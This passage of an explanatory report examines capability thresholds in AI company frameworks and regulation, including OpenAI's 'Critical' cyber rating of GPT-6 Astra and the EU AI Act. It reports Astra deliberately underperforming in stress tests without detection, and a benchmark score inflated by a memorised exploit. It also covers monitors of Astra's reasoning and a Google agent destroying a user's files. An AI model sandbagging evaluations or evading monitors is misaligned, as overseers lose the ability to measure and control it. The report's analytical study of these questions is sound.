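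Both methods are also best suited to harms that happen at a definite time. Murray and colleagues don't claim that theirs covers diffuse effects such as disruption of the labour market. Wisakanto and colleagues do want to cover slow harms, and their list of ways that risks spread includes small harms that accumulate. They accept that these are often hard to estimate numerically, so assessors usually have to rely on judgement. Past incidents are little help, because Li and colleagues' databases define an incident as a single event.

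The payment agent could cause a slow harm of this kind. If it overpaid suppliers by $1,000 for each of 300,000 small companies over several years, the losses would total $300 million and reach the same severity level as the fraud. No company would lose enough to investigate. With no criminal to imagine, an assessor would find this pathway only by adding up losses that each look too small to list.

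## Capability thresholds in company frameworks and in law

Companies and regulators use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they require extra precautions. They rely on these more than on estimates like the one for the payment fraud, which inform few decisions to release a model. Hacking skill increases gradually, but a company either releases a model or holds it back, so someone has to choose the level of skill at which that decision changes.

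OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, defines its High threshold for biological and chemical capability by the harm a model could make possible. A model reaches High if it can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI tests for this with a group of evaluations, most with a pass mark based on how well experts do, and allows a margin for errors in the test. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must put safeguards against misuse in place before release and keep the model's weights under strong security.

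The margin allowed for hidden ability can change a test result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a 60-question multiple-choice test of practical know-how and troubleshooting, with a pass mark of 80%. Astra scored 63%, partly because it declined to answer about a quarter of the questions fully. Because a refusal can hide an ability, OpenAI counted all of these as correct, which raised the score to 90%. With this adjustment, Astra passed three of the four tests for the High level instead of two, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

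A margin also has to cover progress between tests. Suppose that hacking becomes unacceptably dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and that the company tests every three months. The horizon could grow by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, before the next test. If attackers could also get 1.5 times as much out of the model as the testers did, the alarm would have to go off at:

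40 ÷ 1.78 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 15 hours

These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a sensible trigger can be far below the dangerous level. However, a low trigger can also put safeguards on a harmless model, which hinders legitimate work.

### From a list of abilities to company rules

In May 2023 Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several other organisations published *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*. The paper listed nine dangerous capabilities a model could have: hacking, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, AI development, awareness of its own situation, and the ability to copy itself and survive outside its developer's control. It proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful goals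 itself. It did not specify the level at which each capability became dangerous.

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. OpenAI now tracks only three areas closely: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. To be tracked, a capability must plausibly lead to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

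Persuasion did not meet these criteria, and OpenAI removed it from the framework in April 2025. OpenAI made long-term autonomy, self-copying and deliberate underperformance on tests "research categories", which it studies but has not set thresholds for.

Companies can also set different thresholds for the same capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for automated research, which Anthropic would consider crossed if AI made two years' progress in one year and automation was a plausible cause. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical self-improvement is that, for several months, each new generation of model arrives in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. If AI progress tripled in speed, it could cross Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's on this measure.

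### How three companies treat hacking

OpenAI defines two levels of cyber capability. Both definitions include "hardened", or well-protected, targets, and the definition of Critical also includes zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about.

| Level | What the model can do | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Safeguards against misuse before release, strong security, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
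| Critical | Build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels for many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security |

OpenAI begins with automated tests, using the strongest settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Staff can then ask for "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or studies by outside evaluators. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

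Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version set the cyber level at the point where a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm. This threshold depends on the damage attackers could do, while OpenAI's depends on what a tester could watch a model do. Damage is closer to what matters, but measuring it requires a chain of estimates like those in the previous section.

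To leave a safety margin, Google DeepMind runs early-warning evaluations and says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical capability level (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain fields. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, assesses the new levels favourably but finds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

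Anthropic's policy has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and automated research. None is specifically about hacking. Anthropic still held back Claude Mythos Preview, largely because of its hacking skill, so a company can act without a threshold. But nobody outside the company could have predicted what level of skill would lead to that decision, or what would lead Anthropic to reverse it.

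### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, which no earlier OpenAI model had received.

The evidence included comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. The last three rows of the table come from Irregular, an outside security company.

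| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Programs taken apart without their source code (best of four tries) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Software like that which OpenAI uses to contain its models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| The hardest of those attacks | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

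Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI suspects this score overstates Astra's skill. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw from its training data. OpenAI therefore made a new version of the benchmark from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

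OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra broke out of the browser's protections, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the defences in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

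This is strong evidence that Astra can break into some well-protected software by itself. It is less clear whether Astra meets the exact wording. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI described the operating system its experts used as hardened, so the answer depends partly on what "hardened" means. The first condition also requires success against "many" critical systems, and OpenAI withheld the names and details of its targets to protect their users. OpenAI had published a pass mark for each biology test but gave none for the cyber tests, and the rating was a judgement on all the evidence together. AISI's later results on Zero Energy support the rating, mainly under the second condition.

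A Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI stopped only some work. On 7 August it paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet its new security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. That run restarted on 28 August. The threshold was not the only cause of these delays, because the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, which involved a different model.

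The rating led OpenAI to take several precautions. It encrypted saved copies of Astra and extended its monitoring to all internal work in which the model uses tools. The monitors check Astra's reasoning as well as its actions. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed for the work it covers.

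OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming its Critical rating. This did not prevent the release, but it restricted who could use the capability behind the rating. In a test of writing attack code to demonstrate a flaw, Astra completed 2.4% of requests with the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders.

The framework arguably worked, because OpenAI found a dangerous ability before release and strengthened its safeguards in time. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the document in August 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), so it had to work out much of the Critical standard while already training a model that might need it. OpenAI also ran most of the tests, interpreted the threshold and judged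 its own safeguards sufficient. In its favour, it did not choose a lower rating, which would have been cheaper and easier to defend given Irregular's findings.

### The EU's "high-impact capabilities"

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, so capabilities that met it in 2024 might be ordinary today.

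Comparing every model with the best ones would be slow, so the Act also uses training computation as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common approximation for the operations in training is:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four to calculate how to adjust the weights. A model with 100 billion weights passes the limit after about 17 trillion tokens.

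A developer can do this calculation before training starts, without guessing which abilities will appear. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the limit, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the limit, for instance because of the model's abilities or number of users.

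Training compute is an imperfect guide to capability. A technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 would let a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations match one trained at the limit. Small models that learn from larger ones can also be much stronger than their own training compute suggests. The presumption therefore works best for choosing which models to examine. The Act lets the Commission change the limit as technology improves.

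Developers can show they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice. The Code lists affordances as well as capabilities and propensities, so an assessor of the payment agent would have reason to examine its permissions even if its planning had not improved.

The Code requires developers to assess four risks in every case, and to look for others: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, they divide models into tiers, defined at least partly by capability, and leave a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, they must take measures such as restricting the model or withholding it. The Code leaves the exact tiers to the developers, so it does not specify how much hacking ability is too much. Unlike a company's private policy, it works alongside a law under which the Commission can fine developers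 up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These rules cover capabilities that nobody planned. The presumption applies whatever the developer was trying to build, and the Code's lists do not distinguish between intended and emergent abilities. The Code also calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, and for developers to monitor models after release. The Act notes that a model's full abilities may become clear only once people are using it. The largest gap is that a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations may have a surprising ability and reach the market before anyone has a reason to examine it.

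The law has also widened what companies assess. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets the Code and a Californian law. This document includes harmful manipulation, which is closely related to persuasion, a category OpenAI had removed from its own framework a year earlier.

### US practice without published thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes their capability thresholds. The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and lets each company choose its own thresholds. A company that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

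The federal government has acted more directly but with less explanation. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The analysis concludes that this amounts to a licensing system in practice.

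A developer cannot test its model against a threshold that the government has not published. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, a level at which its framework permits release with safeguards, but the government wanted tighter limits. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials found a danger that OpenAI missed or applied a stricter standard to the same evidence. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

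Without a published threshold, officials can respond to an ability that isn't on any list, use classified information and avoid telling attackers which abilities worry them most. But unless officials state what level of capability triggers a response and what that response is, nobody can check whether they treat similar models alike, or whether 19 days off the market made Anthropic's models any safer.

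### What thresholds catch and what they miss

Supporters of thresholds can point out that a company can measure a model's hacking skill before release but can only guess how many criminals will use the model. Setting a threshold in advance also gives staff time to prepare and makes it harder to explain away an alarming result under pressure to launch. Anthropic considers the pressure its earlier policy put on the company one of that policy's successes. Voluntary rules can also give legislators something to build on. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

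A measurable rule leaves out many harms. None of the wrongful arrests that followed face searches would count as severe under OpenAI's definition. Nor would the $500 million payment fraud, since the threshold of "hundreds of billions" of dollars is at least 400 times as much. When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution told Fortune (2025) that the decision ignored context and was another example of the technology industry's "hubris". Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might instead deal with persuasion through its usage rules or leave it to society and regulators. OpenAI gives much the same explanation, which is reasonable for a harm that builds up slowly across many companies' products, but the decision means that no level of persuasive skill triggers a halt.

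Thresholds also tend to cover one ability at a time. The payment agent could have everything it needs to commit fraud without coming near a cyber or biological threshold. OpenAI partly addresses this by requiring extra evidence of safety when a model can act alone for long periods, but only if the model has already reached High capability in one of the three tracked areas.

A threshold triggered by greater skill is also poorly suited to hazards that come from incompetence. The Google agent that destroyed a user's files would have been less dangerous if it had been better at checking its work, and no cyber or biology test would have flagged it. The EU's propensity list includes unreliability and making things up, so an assessor following the Code would at least have to consider such failures. The Act also addresses some harms that require no advanced ability by banning certain biometric uses.

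A model might also score below a threshold on purpose. In stress tests, OpenAI staff told Astra to underperform without being caught, and it was able to do so. OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall than Sol, but a low score becomes weaker evidence as models get better at hiding what they can do. OpenAI's framework calls for methods that overcome such behaviour or for a cautious upper estimate of the model's capabilities.

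The most serious objection is that companies can change their own rules. Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with plans it expects to carry out on its own and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The policy went through five versions between February and July.

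Anthropic argues that the danger depends on every developer. If one careful company stopped while the others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on leading models. That could well happen, but every company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will stop, even if each would prefer a general pause. Anthropic has tried to address this by adding commitments that apply when it is confident its competitors are taking the same precautions.

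OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the other company. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

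A company can revise its framework without weakening it. OpenAI could not have written detailed rules for Astra in 2023, and it has retired several tests because its models had become too capable for them. A law like California's requires a company to publish its reasons for a change, which helps outsiders judge whether the change is useful or just convenient for the company.

Both companies have also begun to rely less on fixed levels. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety once a model passes a threshold, and it thinks outside bodies should ultimately judge whether the argument is good enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company would have to explain why training was safe even if its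 tests had found nothing, which would offer some protection against abilities nobody had thought to test for.
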